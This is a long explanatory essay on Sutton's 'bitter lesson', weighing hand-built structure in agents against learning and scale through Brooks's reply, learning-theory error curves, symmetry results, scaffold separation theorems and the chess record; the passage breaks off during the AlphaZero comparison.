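# Whether hand-built structure in agents is outcompeted by learning and scale

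## The claim that learning and scale beat hand-built structure

Designers of artificial agents, such as robots or programs that write software, have to decide how much of an agent's behaviour to fix themselves and how much to leave to learning. Hand-built structure is anything they fix in advance, such as a planner, a controller, a set of skills or a workflow. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argued that such structure helps for a while and then loses to general methods that exploit growing computation. Researchers have debated this claim, now known as the bitter lesson, ever since. It matters for AI safety because designers build in some structure to keep a system's behaviour within what they intend.

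To get a four-legged robot across rough ground, engineers might write a walking controller, a program that takes a commanded speed and direction and works out, many times a second, what each leg joint should do. They then add a neural network that chooses the speed and direction from camera images. This network is the robot's policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, and it improves with practice. But the controller stays fixed, and so do the few commands the network can use to move the legs. If the robot needs to jump and the controller can't make it jump, the network can't learn to do so through practice.

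In robotics, a primitive is a ready-made function that an agent can call. A low-level primitive such as "solve for joint angles" leaves the agent more to work out than a high-level one such as "grasp this object". A designer can add more structure than the walking robot has, for example with task and motion planning (TAMP), in which a program searches over symbolic steps, such as "open the drawer, then take the cup", together with the geometry and motions that carry them out. A designer can instead train an end-to-end policy, one network that maps observations to actions with no hand-written stages in between. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end policy built from a network already trained on images and text.

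Programmers face the same choice when they build software agents. Suppose a programmer writes a loop that uses a language model to fix bugs. The loop prompts the model for a plan, then for code that follows it, then runs the tests and returns any failures to the model for another try. The programmer set the order of these steps by hand, although the model learned how to write code. The program around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control flow, is called the scaffold (or the harness in many papers), and the trained model is called the backbone. In this loop, the backbone can't write a test first or skip the plan for a one-line fix, even when that would work better.

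Rewards fall outside the definition, although people write those too. A reward sets the task, and hand-built structure is part of the means.

### Sutton's argument

The essay fills two printed pages. Its core is a set of four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
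3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold up further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Search here means trying many possible continuations and keeping the best. Sutton singles out search and learning because he thinks they can use any amount of computation.

The four steps assume that computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton reads Moore's law broadly, as a continuing exponential fall in the price of a unit of computation. If, for example, the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys $2^{t/2}$ times as much computation after $t$ years, which is a little under three times as much after three years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A researcher on a three-year project therefore isn't far wrong to treat computation as constant, though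 the same assumption would be a mistake over twenty years. When computation is constant, human knowledge is one of the few ways left to improve a system.

Sutton gives social and technical reasons for expecting the gains from built-in knowledge to level off even as computation gets cheaper. The social reasons are that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and that people grow committed to what they have invested in. On the technical side, he thinks human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that leave it less able to use computation, and that the world is too complex for any designer's simple account of space, objects or other agents to capture. He also grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other". Experiments that add and remove structure can test the technical reasons, but they reveal little about the social ones, which concern how people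 spend their careers.

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed far more computation, and the statistical methods won. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and much larger training sets. In vision, early researchers looked for edges, generalized cylinders or hand-designed image features known as SIFT. Neural networks displaced all of these, and Sutton writes that modern networks keep only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances".

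Sutton would still build "meta-methods" into an agent, methods that can discover and store the world's complexity, and leave the discoveries themselves to the agent. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his later view that discovery requires a system to generate variations, evaluate them, and keep the ones that work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he described an agent with four parts: a policy, a value function that predicts how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model of what each action would lead to. Somebody has to choose those four parts, so they are also hand-built structure by the definition above. Sutton objects to building in content, meaning what a designer believes about chess, speech, or the shapes of objects.

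### A history, a forecast and a piece of advice

People read the bitter lesson as a summary of the past, as a forecast, and as advice to researchers. Any one of these could be right without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

The historical reading of the claim has the most support. Language technology has followed the same pattern as speech and vision. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out that today's chatbots use none of the syntactic parsers, logical forms or knowledge representation techniques that dominated AI in the late twentieth century. Sutton told Patel that the field once called search and learning "weak" methods because they lacked the power of human knowledge, and that these methods "have just totally won". But his essay reviews four prominent fields that all support his claim and does not say how many went the other way. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*,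 a note introducing a reprint of the essay, DeLong (2025) accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, then asks where the boundary of that success lies. Answering him would require looking for domains where built-in knowledge kept its lead as computation grew. A handful of such domains would show that general methods win often but not always, which is much less useful for a designer to know.

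The lesson is less reliable as a forecast, and Sutton has partly disowned it as one. In the interview with Patel, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years. Yet in the same interview he said he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake large language models, which use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge, once the supply of human text runs short. He held the same position after co-founding a company, Oak Lab, in 2026. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

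Patel pressed Sutton on why an agent could not start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but in practice always has been, because people get locked in. He added that he was speculating about the cause. His answer is weak evidence about the next case, because it relies on past cases and gives no mechanism that would have to operate again.

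Sutton's forecast about language models is a different claim from the one about planners and workflows. A language model learned its knowledge from human text rather than having it fixed in advance by a designer, so that knowledge is human but is not hand-built structure. If a system trained purely on experience beat every language model tomorrow, Sutton's forecast would be correct, but the result would not help decide whether a robot should keep its walking controller. For hand-built structure, the relevant evidence is the future price of computation and how quickly performance improves, with and without the structure, as data and computation grow.

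In the conversation with Sequoia Capital, Sutton summed up his advice as not being distracted by human knowledge and working on methods that will scale with computation. Designers of language-model agents have taken up this advice. *SimpleEvol* (2026), which presents a framework for having language models devise problem-solving heuristics, cites the lesson as grounds for a simpler design. It argues that elaborate population management and hand-crafted operators do not reliably improve results, and that a lighter framework may let improvements in the backbone model lead more directly to better solutions. The "may" is fair, because this is a design bet that only a test across successive backbones could settle.

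The slogan "Scale Is All You Need" is a cruder version of the advice. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the slogan to the essay, acknowledges that readers may have misread the essay, and argues that scale is necessary for progress but not sufficient. Sutton seems to agree. In an IBM interview published in German, *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, he said that more computing power helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. He told his hosts at Sequoia that researchers do need fancy algorithms, provided the algorithms scale.

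Whether the advice is good depends on how soon its recipient needs results. Step two of the argument is that hand-built structure works better in the short term. An engineer who has to ship a warehouse robot next spring can therefore accept the whole essay and still write the controller by hand.

### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied with *A Better Lesson*. He gave several reasons for thinking Sutton wrong, most of which were versions of the complaint that Sutton counted only some of the human effort.

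Brooks began with convolution, a human-designed method that applies the same small filter at every position in an image so that a network can recognise an object wherever it appears. He estimated that making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. Sutton had already granted that modern vision systems still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". He treats them as the small remainder after the field discarded nearly everything else, while Brooks thinks they made the success possible. Brooks's estimate is the part of this dispute that an experiment can check, but he offered no measurement for it.

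Brooks next argued that learning moves human work elsewhere instead of eliminating it. He cited an autonomous-driving network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that error, he argued, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red under changing light, an ability called colour constancy. The network had not learned this from tens of millions of training images. People could collect and label more images to teach it this, but Brooks considered that as much a way of building in knowledge as writing a colour-constancy stage. He said the same of designing a particular architecture and training regime for each problem. He called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out of the account.

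It seems right to count the human effort that goes into learned systems, and anyone comparing the cost of two systems should include labelling and tuning. But that effort is less of a problem for Sutton's technical claim. A learner can revise what it learned from examples when further examples contradict it, whereas a hand-written stage stays as its author left it. Two systems can therefore contain equal human effort and still differ in how much they gain from the next tenfold increase in computation.

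Brooks also observed that people learn from a handful of examples where machines may need billions, and concluded that the machines must be missing something. One of his readers suggested that it might be the modular brain architecture that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, which means no child begins as a blank slate. This supports starting with structure, but gives less support to having engineers write it, since evolution is itself a long process of variation and selection, close to what Sutton means by a method of discovery.

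Brooks's last points concerned money and energy. Training at the largest scale was already too expensive for individuals and even large university departments. Chips were improving more slowly, and some computer architects reported that the time it took for computation on a single chip to double was stretching from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computing needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Brooks concluded that the field should judge any approach by all the resources it uses, including human ingenuity, and by its carbon emissions.

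The slowdown of single chips does not directly refute Sutton's premise, because he wrote about the price of computation, not chip speed. Limited power is a harder problem for a robot that has to carry its computer. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton now wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. He hopes to do this with better learning algorithms rather than by returning to built-in domain knowledge.

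### Where a designer's knowledge can go

Sutton and Andrew Barto, his long-time colleague, gave practical advice on prior knowledge in their textbook on reinforcement learning. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent that at each step finds itself in a state $s$, picks an action $a$ from the set $A(s)$ available in that state, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it picks $a$ in $s$. Its value function is the total future reward it can expect from each state, usually with later rewards counting for less:

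$$v_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s\right], \quad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

Sutton and Barto write that designers should use the reward to tell the agent what they want achieved, never how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. In a footnote, Sutton and Barto add that knowledge about how to achieve the goal should go into the initial policy or the initial value function.

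Both of those are starting points, and learning moves an agent away from its starting points. A small calculation shows how fast. Let the designer guess that a state is worth $v_0$, and let the agent treat the guess as if it came from $n_0$ earlier visits. After $n$ real visits with returns $G_1, \dots, G_n$, its estimate is

$$V(s) = \frac{n_0 v_0 + G_1 + \dots + G_n}{n_0 + n}$$

and the guess carries a weight of $n_0/(n_0+n)$. With $n_0 = 10$ and 990 real visits the weight is one per cent. A good guess saves the agent a lot of early blunders, and a bad one costs it some time, but in the end experience decides. Built-in structure that makes some behaviours likelier, and that enough training can override, is a structural prior.

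The same chapter contains an example of the other possibility, a hard restriction, which is built-in structure that makes some behaviours impossible for the learner however much it trains. A mobile robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Engineers have given it components for navigation and for controlling its arm, and a learning agent makes the high-level decisions. When the battery is low, the agent can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. When the battery is high, it can only search or wait, because the designers judged that recharging would then always be foolish and left it out of the available actions. The probability of recharging in that state is therefore zero, whatever the agent experiences.

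In the textbook's version of the office, the restriction does no harm because a robot with a high battery can always complete a search safely. But if someone locked the charging room at five, the robot should top up at half past four, and the agent could never learn this because the restriction stops it from recharging when its battery is high. Another reader who commented on Brooks's essay described the designer's problem well, saying that the trick is to rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and that it is not at all obvious how.

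The line between a hard restriction and a prior isn't always clear in real systems. A convolutional layer can only apply the same filters at every position, however much it is trained, but later layers can still learn that position matters. And a prior so strong that the agent never tries the alternative works much like a restriction, because the agent never gets the experience that could correct it.

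The bitter lesson also bears on alignment. Suppose a designer wants a coding agent to leave a company's live database alone. She can give it a structural prior by training it on examples of good conduct, or a hard restriction by withholding the password, provided the agent has no other way in. Both are alignment levers, which are design choices made to keep a system behaving as its designers intend. Further training for some other goal may erode the prior. The restriction survives training, but it may reduce performance or require more time or money, and that loss is the alignment tax. If Sutton is right about structure in general and about this kind in particular, the tax rises as computation grows, and competitors will be more tempted to give their agents the password.

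### What "outcompeted" has to mean

A learned system may beat a hand-built one because it has a better backbone, more hardware or easier tasks, so the win alone doesn't show that learning beats hand-built structure. A fair test is a matched comparison, in which the systems have the same backbone, time, hardware and tasks, and differ only in the structure under study.

*When AI Designs AI* (2026) reports 36 pairs of runs in which AI agents designed machine-learning methods. The runs in each pair differed only in whether the agent received a prepared set of human papers and code. These references improved the result in 20 pairs, worsened it in 15 and made no difference in one, a split that could easily arise by chance. Reference papers are human knowledge rather than hand-built structure, since an agent can ignore them, but the same method can test hand-built structure.

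Sutton says that structure leads at first and trails later, so either result at a single scale is consistent with his claim, even when the systems are well matched. Let $S(c)$ be the performance of the more structured system when it gets an amount $c$ of data or computation, and $L(c)$ that of the less structured one. The crossover point is the value of $c$ at which $L$ overtakes $S$. To find out whether and where this happens, an experimenter has to repeat the matched comparison at several values of $c$ and plot both curves. The structured system has to receive the extra computation too, or the test only shows that more computation beats less. The likely shapes of the curves follow from a simple model of a learner's errors.

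So "outcompeted" should mean that learning overtakes hand-built structure in a matched comparison, with amounts of data and computation that people can obtain. The limit on data and computation matters a good deal in robotics, where each example can take a minute of a real machine's time. If learning pulled ahead only after a billion demonstrations, Sutton would be right in principle, but the walking controller would stay in use for decades.

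The choice of metric can also decide the result. In *The Wrong Classroom*, a response to both essays, Bailey (2019) traces the quarrel to a confusion between a metric and a goal. On her account, researchers took up chess because they thought a machine would have to reason like a person to play it well. Search then won the games without that reasoning. One camp saw this as a triumph, while the other concluded that chess had failed to test what it was meant to test. The choice of metric can matter in the same way for safety-relevant structure. A scaffold that requires human approval before each risky step will do worse on tasks completed per hour, but may easily do better if the score also counts damage.

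Few experiments meet all these conditions, despite the confidence of the debate. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models for structured data, contrasts Sutton's view with that of Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio, who hold that a system generalises reliably to unfamiliar situations only if it has built-in assumptions that scale alone does not supply. The review covers nine types of data and still finds an unfilled gap in controlled experiments.

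## What theory predicts about when structure helps and when it limits a learner

A learner needs assumptions to generalise from the examples it has seen to the ones it hasn't. *The Illusion of Replacement* uses the no-free-lunch theorem to explain the structure in specialised architectures. Under this theorem, without assumptions about where the data come from, no learning algorithm can outperform every other across all possible tasks. So even an "unstructured" learner has assumptions, though broader ones. Adding a narrower assumption helps the learner if it is correct and hurts it if it is wrong, and learning theory offers ways to calculate both effects.

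### Estimation error and approximation error

A learner that picks a rule from a limited set can make two kinds of error. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find the best rule in the set. Approximation error remains even after the learner finds that rule, because the set excludes the right answer.

The can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's textbook can have both kinds of error. In its first week it wastes time because it hardly knows the office, and this estimation error shrinks with practice. Its inability to recharge before the charging room closes is approximation error, which more practice would not reduce.

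Structure usually trades one error for the other. With fewer rules to choose from, a learner needs fewer examples to choose well, but the right rule is more likely to be missing. Suppose a structured learner has error $E_S$ and an unstructured one has error $E_L$ after $n$ examples, with

$$E_S(n) = 0.08 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad E_L(n) = \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The numbers are invented, but the square root is a common rate in learning theory. It means that quadrupling the data halves the estimation error. The 0.08 is the structured learner's approximation error.

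| Examples | Structured | Unstructured | Structured, without the 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.082 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The structured learner has much lower error at first, the two learners have equal error at 10,000 examples, and by a million the structured learner has about eight times as much. This is the pattern the bitter lesson describes. Setting the two errors equal gives $8/\sqrt{n} = 0.08$, so the crossover is at $n = 10{,}000$. Halving the approximation error to 0.04 would move the crossover to 40,000 examples, so structure that is only slightly wrong can stay ahead for a long time.

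Whether the structure helps also depends on how much error the designer can tolerate. Reaching an error of 0.15 takes about 820 examples with the structure and about 4,400 without it, but the structured learner can never reach 0.05.

If the structure is correct, both the 0.08 and the crossover disappear. The unstructured learner always needs 25 times as much data to reach the same error, because its estimation error is five times as large and falls only with the square root of the data. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 40,000 examples with the structure and a million without it.

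How much that factor of 25 matters depends on how long each example takes to collect. On a robot that needs a minute for each one, 40,000 examples take four weeks and a million take almost two years. In a simulator that produces a thousand a second, the same amounts take 40 seconds and 17 minutes, so writing a controller by hand isn't worth the 16 minutes it saves. The bitter lesson therefore holds only when the structure is wrong or too narrow, or when data become easy to collect. Sutton wrote about computation rather than data, but a simulator uses computation to produce data.

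### How much a correct assumption is worth

Symmetry is the kind of structure whose benefit theorists can most easily quantify. A task has a symmetry if some change to the input does not change the right answer. For example, a cat in a photograph is still a cat if it is moved to the left. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023) proved in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* that a learner with a correct, finite group $G$ of such changes built in performs as if it had $n \times |G|$ examples instead of $n$, where $|G|$ is the number of changes in the group.

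An image of $m$ by $m$ pixels has $m^2$ possible shifts if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so one 32-by-32 image counts as 1,024 examples. If the input is a set of ten objects whose order doesn't matter, one example counts as $10!$, or about 3.6 million. Brooks estimated that learning without built-in convolution would take many orders of magnitude more computation. The theorem gives three orders of magnitude for a small image, but that figure applies to examples rather than computation and covers only the shift symmetry that convolution provides.

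The assumptions are strict. The learner uses kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions and that neural networks resemble only in certain regimes. The data are independent samples from a smooth, bounded space, and the true function is smooth and obeys the symmetry exactly. Under these conditions, Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved a matching lower bound, meaning that no other method can improve on this rate across all such functions by more than a constant factor. An earlier paper on kernel methods, *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), shows that the gain depends on the amount of data and approaches the full size of the group only as the data grow, so a learner with a small dataset may gain less.

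For continuous symmetries, such as rotation through any angle, the gain can be larger. The symmetry reduces the number of dimensions in which the function can vary, so the error falls faster as examples are added. In the theorem, the error shrinks as $n^{-s/(s+d/2)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $s$ measures smoothness. If $s = 4$ and a symmetry cuts $d$ from four to two, then, ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 316 examples with the symmetry and 1,000 without it. Reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 100,000 examples with the symmetry and 1,000,000 without it. The advantage grows from a factor of about three to a factor of ten, so in this case correct structure becomes more valuable as the required accuracy rises, the opposite of what one would expect from the bitter lesson.

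A simpler setting gives the size of the gap directly. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, compared an ordinary least-squares fit with the same fit averaged over a known symmetry. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true rule is linear and exactly symmetric. With $d$ inputs, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and more than $d+1$ examples, the ordinary fit has the larger expected test error, by

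$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1}$$

Here $\dim A$ is the number of dimensions of possible rules that the symmetry excludes. With 100 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and 201 examples, assuming that the order of the inputs is irrelevant excludes 99 dimensions and reduces the error by 0.99. Assuming only that flipping the sign of one input changes nothing excludes one dimension and reduces the error by 0.01, even if that assumption is just as true. With 100,101 examples, even the first assumption reduces the error by only about 0.001. The benefit never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to justify much engineering.

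### What a wrong assumption costs

A network with a built-in symmetry has to give the same answer to every input that the symmetry treats as equivalent. If the correct answers to those inputs differ, the network can do no better than give the most common one and get the rest wrong. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to derive a lower bound on error that holds however much data the network gets.

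They tested it on printed digits, with a network that ignores quarter turns and reflections. A 6 looks like a 9 when turned upside down, so the network should get half of all sixes and nines wrong, and its overall accuracy should not exceed 90 per cent. It scored slightly more, 92.5 per cent, probably because in some fonts an upside-down 9 differs a little from a 6. An ordinary convolutional network scored 96.6 per cent. On sixes alone, the network that ignores turns and reflections scored 63 per cent and the ordinary one scored 95 per cent.

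Wang and colleagues also trained a robot policy that mirrors its action whenever the scene is mirrored. Mirroring is correct for stacking a triangle on a cube, but wrong for a sorting task in which the red cube must always go to the left. If the policy moves the cube to the left in one scene, it must move it to the right in the mirrored scene, so it should sort correctly only half the time. If a fraction $c$ of the tasks are stacking, its success rate can't exceed $0.5 + 0.5c$, which is 75 per cent for an even mixture. The measured success rates stayed close to this limit as $c$ varied, while an ordinary network's hardly changed.

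Structure can also hurt a learner even when it doesn't rule out the right answer. In another version of the sorting task, the two sides of the table were different shades of grey, so the mirror-symmetric policy could in principle have learned to tell them apart. It succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time, against 99.5 per cent for the ordinary network. Unlike the ordinary network, which could distinguish left from right directly, the mirror-symmetric policy had to learn which shade belonged to which side.

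Approximation error can grow abruptly as a designer simplifies a problem. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports experiments in which a program merged situations if each available action had nearly the same long-run value in both, leaving the agent fewer situations to learn about. In a simulated taxi task, performance was fairly stable up to a tolerance of 0.02 for differences in value, then fell sharply. Beyond that tolerance, merging removed information the taxi needed to reach its goal, and the agent earned no reward for getting close.

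Many real symmetries hold only partially, and a designer can build a partial symmetry into the model. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (Petrache, 2023) compares how far the model and the data each depart from exact symmetry, and derives conditions under which a given departure in the model is best. A designer has to know roughly how asymmetric the data are to use such a result.

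### How quickly a prior washes out

A designer who is unsure of an assumption can build it in as a structural prior instead of a hard restriction. Suppose a learner starts out favouring its built-in habit over some alternative by odds of 1,000 to 1, and each observation favours the alternative by 1.1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies odds by the strength of each independent piece of evidence, the odds for the habit after $n$ observations are

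$$\frac{1000}{1.1^{\,n}}$$

The odds drop below 1 at the 73rd observation. Starting at a million to one delays this only until the 145th, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting odds. A hard restriction gives the alternative a starting probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise because evidence only multiplies it.

A prior thus gives much of the early benefit of structure without the permanent approximation error. This makes it attractive when performance is the only concern, but less so when the designer added the habit for safety. If later training slightly rewards the coding agent for touching the live database it was trained to leave alone, making the original habit a thousand times stronger would, on this arithmetic, preserve it for another 72 or 73 observations. Weakening the evidence against it from a factor of 1.1 to 1.01 per observation would extend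 the original 73 observations to 695. Removing the pressure on a habit may therefore be more useful than strengthening it.

Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and nobody can read the odds off a trained model, so the numbers can't be applied to them. The calculation also assumes that the learner tries the alternative often enough to see the contrary evidence.

### When the test differs from the training

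The two curves are based on the assumption that a learner faces the same mixture of situations after training as during it. If the mixture changes, structure can keep an advantage that more training data of the same kind will not remove.

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) uses the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves around an endless grid looking for a goal, and observes only whether its last step took it closer. It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal, then has to find it from much further away. An agent that memorised the best move for each position would have no move for positions it had never visited. But with eight abstract states, one for each direction of travel, an agent can find the goal in close to the shortest time from any distance.

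They prove an upper bound on how much reward an agent can lose in the new conditions. One part of it depends on $k$, the number of abstract states, and $T$, the number of training steps. If the training and test conditions each visit the abstract states in randomly drawn proportions, the expected share of test visits to states the agent has never seen is

$$\frac{k-1}{T+k-1}$$

After 1,000 training steps, the share of unseen states is less than one per cent for an agent with eight abstract states and a half for one with 1,001. But an agent with too few states lumps together situations that call for different actions, so the bound is U-shaped in the number of abstract states, $k$. More training reduces the share of unseen states. The bound also has a term for test conditions in which the abstract states lead to different results than in training, and more of the same training does not change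 that term.

A U-shaped upper bound limits how badly an agent can do, but it doesn't prove that an agent with more states would do worse. Mustakim and Lehnert want learning systems that find small abstractions themselves, which is close to what Sutton means by a meta-method. They don't conclude that people should write the abstractions.

### Why a model may still need its scaffold

Most of the structure considered so far helps by narrowing a learner's choices. A scaffold around a language model can also add something the model lacks, because it calls the model many times and keeps a record between calls. If models could learn through training to do what the scaffold does, scaffolds would be a temporary aid, like those the bitter lesson describes. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) investigates when models can learn this.

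The theorem concerns finding a route on a map of one-way roads. The model only has to look up whether a road runs directly from one town to another. The scaffold does a breadth-first search, querying the model to find the towns one road away from the start, then the new towns one road away from those, and so on until it reaches the destination or runs out of towns. With $N$ towns, the search needs a record of the towns visited and at most $N^2$ queries, or 10,000 for 100 towns.

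Without the scaffold, the model has to decide from the whole map whether any route exists. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do a lot of work in parallel, but the number of steps it can do one after another in a single pass doesn't grow with the map. Complexity theorists model such a network as a circuit of constant depth, and call the problems these circuits can solve $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NL}$, the class of problems a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. Most theorists believe that $\mathsf{NL}$ contains problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, training can't make a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable (polynomial) size answer correctly for every map, because no setting of the weights would work.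 The same transformer can still answer every question it would have been given by the scaffold.

A short chain of thought doesn't add to what the model can compute. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are few enough possible chains for a constant-depth circuit to check them all at once. A much longer chain does add power, which matters because many current models reason at length before they answer.

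The experiments used tiny transformers, with about 680,000 parameters, and two puzzles. In the Dyck-language task, the model had to produce correctly nested strings of 64 brackets of four types. In Sokoban, it had to push a box onto a target on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Gai and colleagues put each model inside a scaffold that either backtracked when a verifier gave a step a low score or, for Sokoban, ran the standard search algorithm A*. They then trained student models of the same size on written records of these runs and tested the students without the scaffold.

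Students trained from scratch on the records did worse than the unscaffolded original model. Students that started from the original model stayed near its level, well below the scaffolded system. Twenty times as many records barely changed the result, and neither longer training nor a different mixture of puzzles closed the gap.

Increasing the student's capacity had a larger effect. On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking scaffold. The gap to the A* scaffold shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as students grew, but no student closed it. Simpler scaffolds were also easier to absorb. One deleted the last four brackets after a mistake and tried again. With bracket frequencies like those in training, one student reached 97 per cent, against 99.6 for the scaffold with a perfect verifier. When the frequencies were reversed, the student reached 68 per cent and the scaffold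 87. In a separate arithmetic task with 20 operations, a model that wrote out 19 or 20 steps matched its scaffolded version, while one that wrote out 18 fell well short.

These results fit the theorem but don't test it directly. The theorem covers every map, as maps grow without limit, while a five-by-five grid has a finite number of positions that a large enough network could memorise. Besides extra steps, the backtracking scaffold had a verifier, in some versions a perfect one, while the student worked alone in a single run. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from information the student never received.

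Gai and colleagues found a similar pattern on competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, a small pretrained language model. A scaffold that combined solutions from 85 calls scored 43.6 per cent, while a student of the same size levelled off near 36 per cent. A student with 4 billion parameters outscored the scaffolded system. This seems to support the bitter lesson, though a matched comparison would also put the scaffold around the larger model. They tested the scaffold on a different 4-billion-parameter model, trained specially for proofs, and found no clear gain with up to seven calls, but a much larger tree of calls did help.

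The theorem shows that a loop around a model can do what the model can't do in one pass, so scaffolds do not always just make up for weak training. But breadth-first search contains no knowledge of any particular map. It is a general search method that uses more computation, which is what Sutton recommends. The theorem is therefore not evidence for a hand-written workflow that encodes someone's opinion about how to fix bugs.

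### Applying the theory to real agents

Nobody knows the equivalent of the 0.08 for a planner or a workflow. Even for symmetries, a designer needs to know how the data are distributed to calculate the bound, which Wang and colleagues name as their main limitation. A rule such as "plan before writing code" isn't a symmetry, so nobody can use the size of a symmetry group to calculate how many examples the rule is worth. An agent's data are also not independent samples, because what it does now affects what it sees next.

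A learner may also acquire structure that nobody built in. Elesedy and Zaidi raise the possibility that ordinary training often favours symmetric solutions whatever the architecture, in which case building in the symmetry would add little. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model has learned the symmetry. *The Illusion of Replacement* describes an experiment on graph problems that kept the graph, task and language model fixed and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. It shouldn't have changed if the model had learned to ignore the wording.

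The curves describe a fixed structure, but engineers revise it. In the two-curve example, halving the approximation error quadruples the crossover point. If the available data double every year, engineers have to halve that error at least every two years to stay ahead indefinitely. Sutton's argument assumes that hand-built systems improve more slowly than computation gets cheaper, which is a claim about engineering that learning theory can't confirm.

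Small experiments can't easily supply the missing number either. Suppose the structured learner from the example has measured errors of 0.28 at 100 examples and 0.18 at 400. Both points fit the true curve, which levels off at 0.08, and a curve proportional to $n^{-0.32}$, which falls towards zero. At a million examples, the true curve gives an error of 0.082 and the other gives about 0.015. The crossover with the unstructured learner comes at 10,000 examples on the true curve and at about 112,000 on the other. Telling the curves apart requires testing with much more data.

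## The record in games

For decades, programmers have used more and more computation to play chess and Go, which makes games the longest test of the bitter lesson. For each game, it helps to know what the designers built in, what their successors removed, and how much stronger or weaker the program became.

### Chess

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, over six games. Sutton counts this as a victory for search over human understanding of chess, and adds that learning played little part in it. Deep Blue searched 100 to 200 million positions a second. But a search has to stop somewhere, and the program then needs an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side is winning. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote in a 2002 paper that its formula had about 8,000 features, most of which they had created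 and tuned by hand. Grandmasters also helped them prepare its opening moves. Nobody replayed the match with a cruder formula, so we can't tell from the result how much the search contributed to the win.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which the company described in full in 2018, used neither the hand-written formula nor the prepared openings. Its designers gave it the rules, and it played millions of games against itself. It used these games to train a neural network to suggest promising moves and predict the result, and a tree search used the suggestions and predictions to choose each move. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading program that then had a hand-written evaluation function, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Sutton, who plays chess himself, told Patel that he was impressed by how patiently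 AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position.

Chess players measure gaps in strength in Elo points. If a draw counts as half a win, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

per game. AlphaZero scored 57 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. The comparison wasn't matched, because AlphaZero ran on specialised chips that Stockfish couldn't use, and better hardware might explain part of a lead that size.

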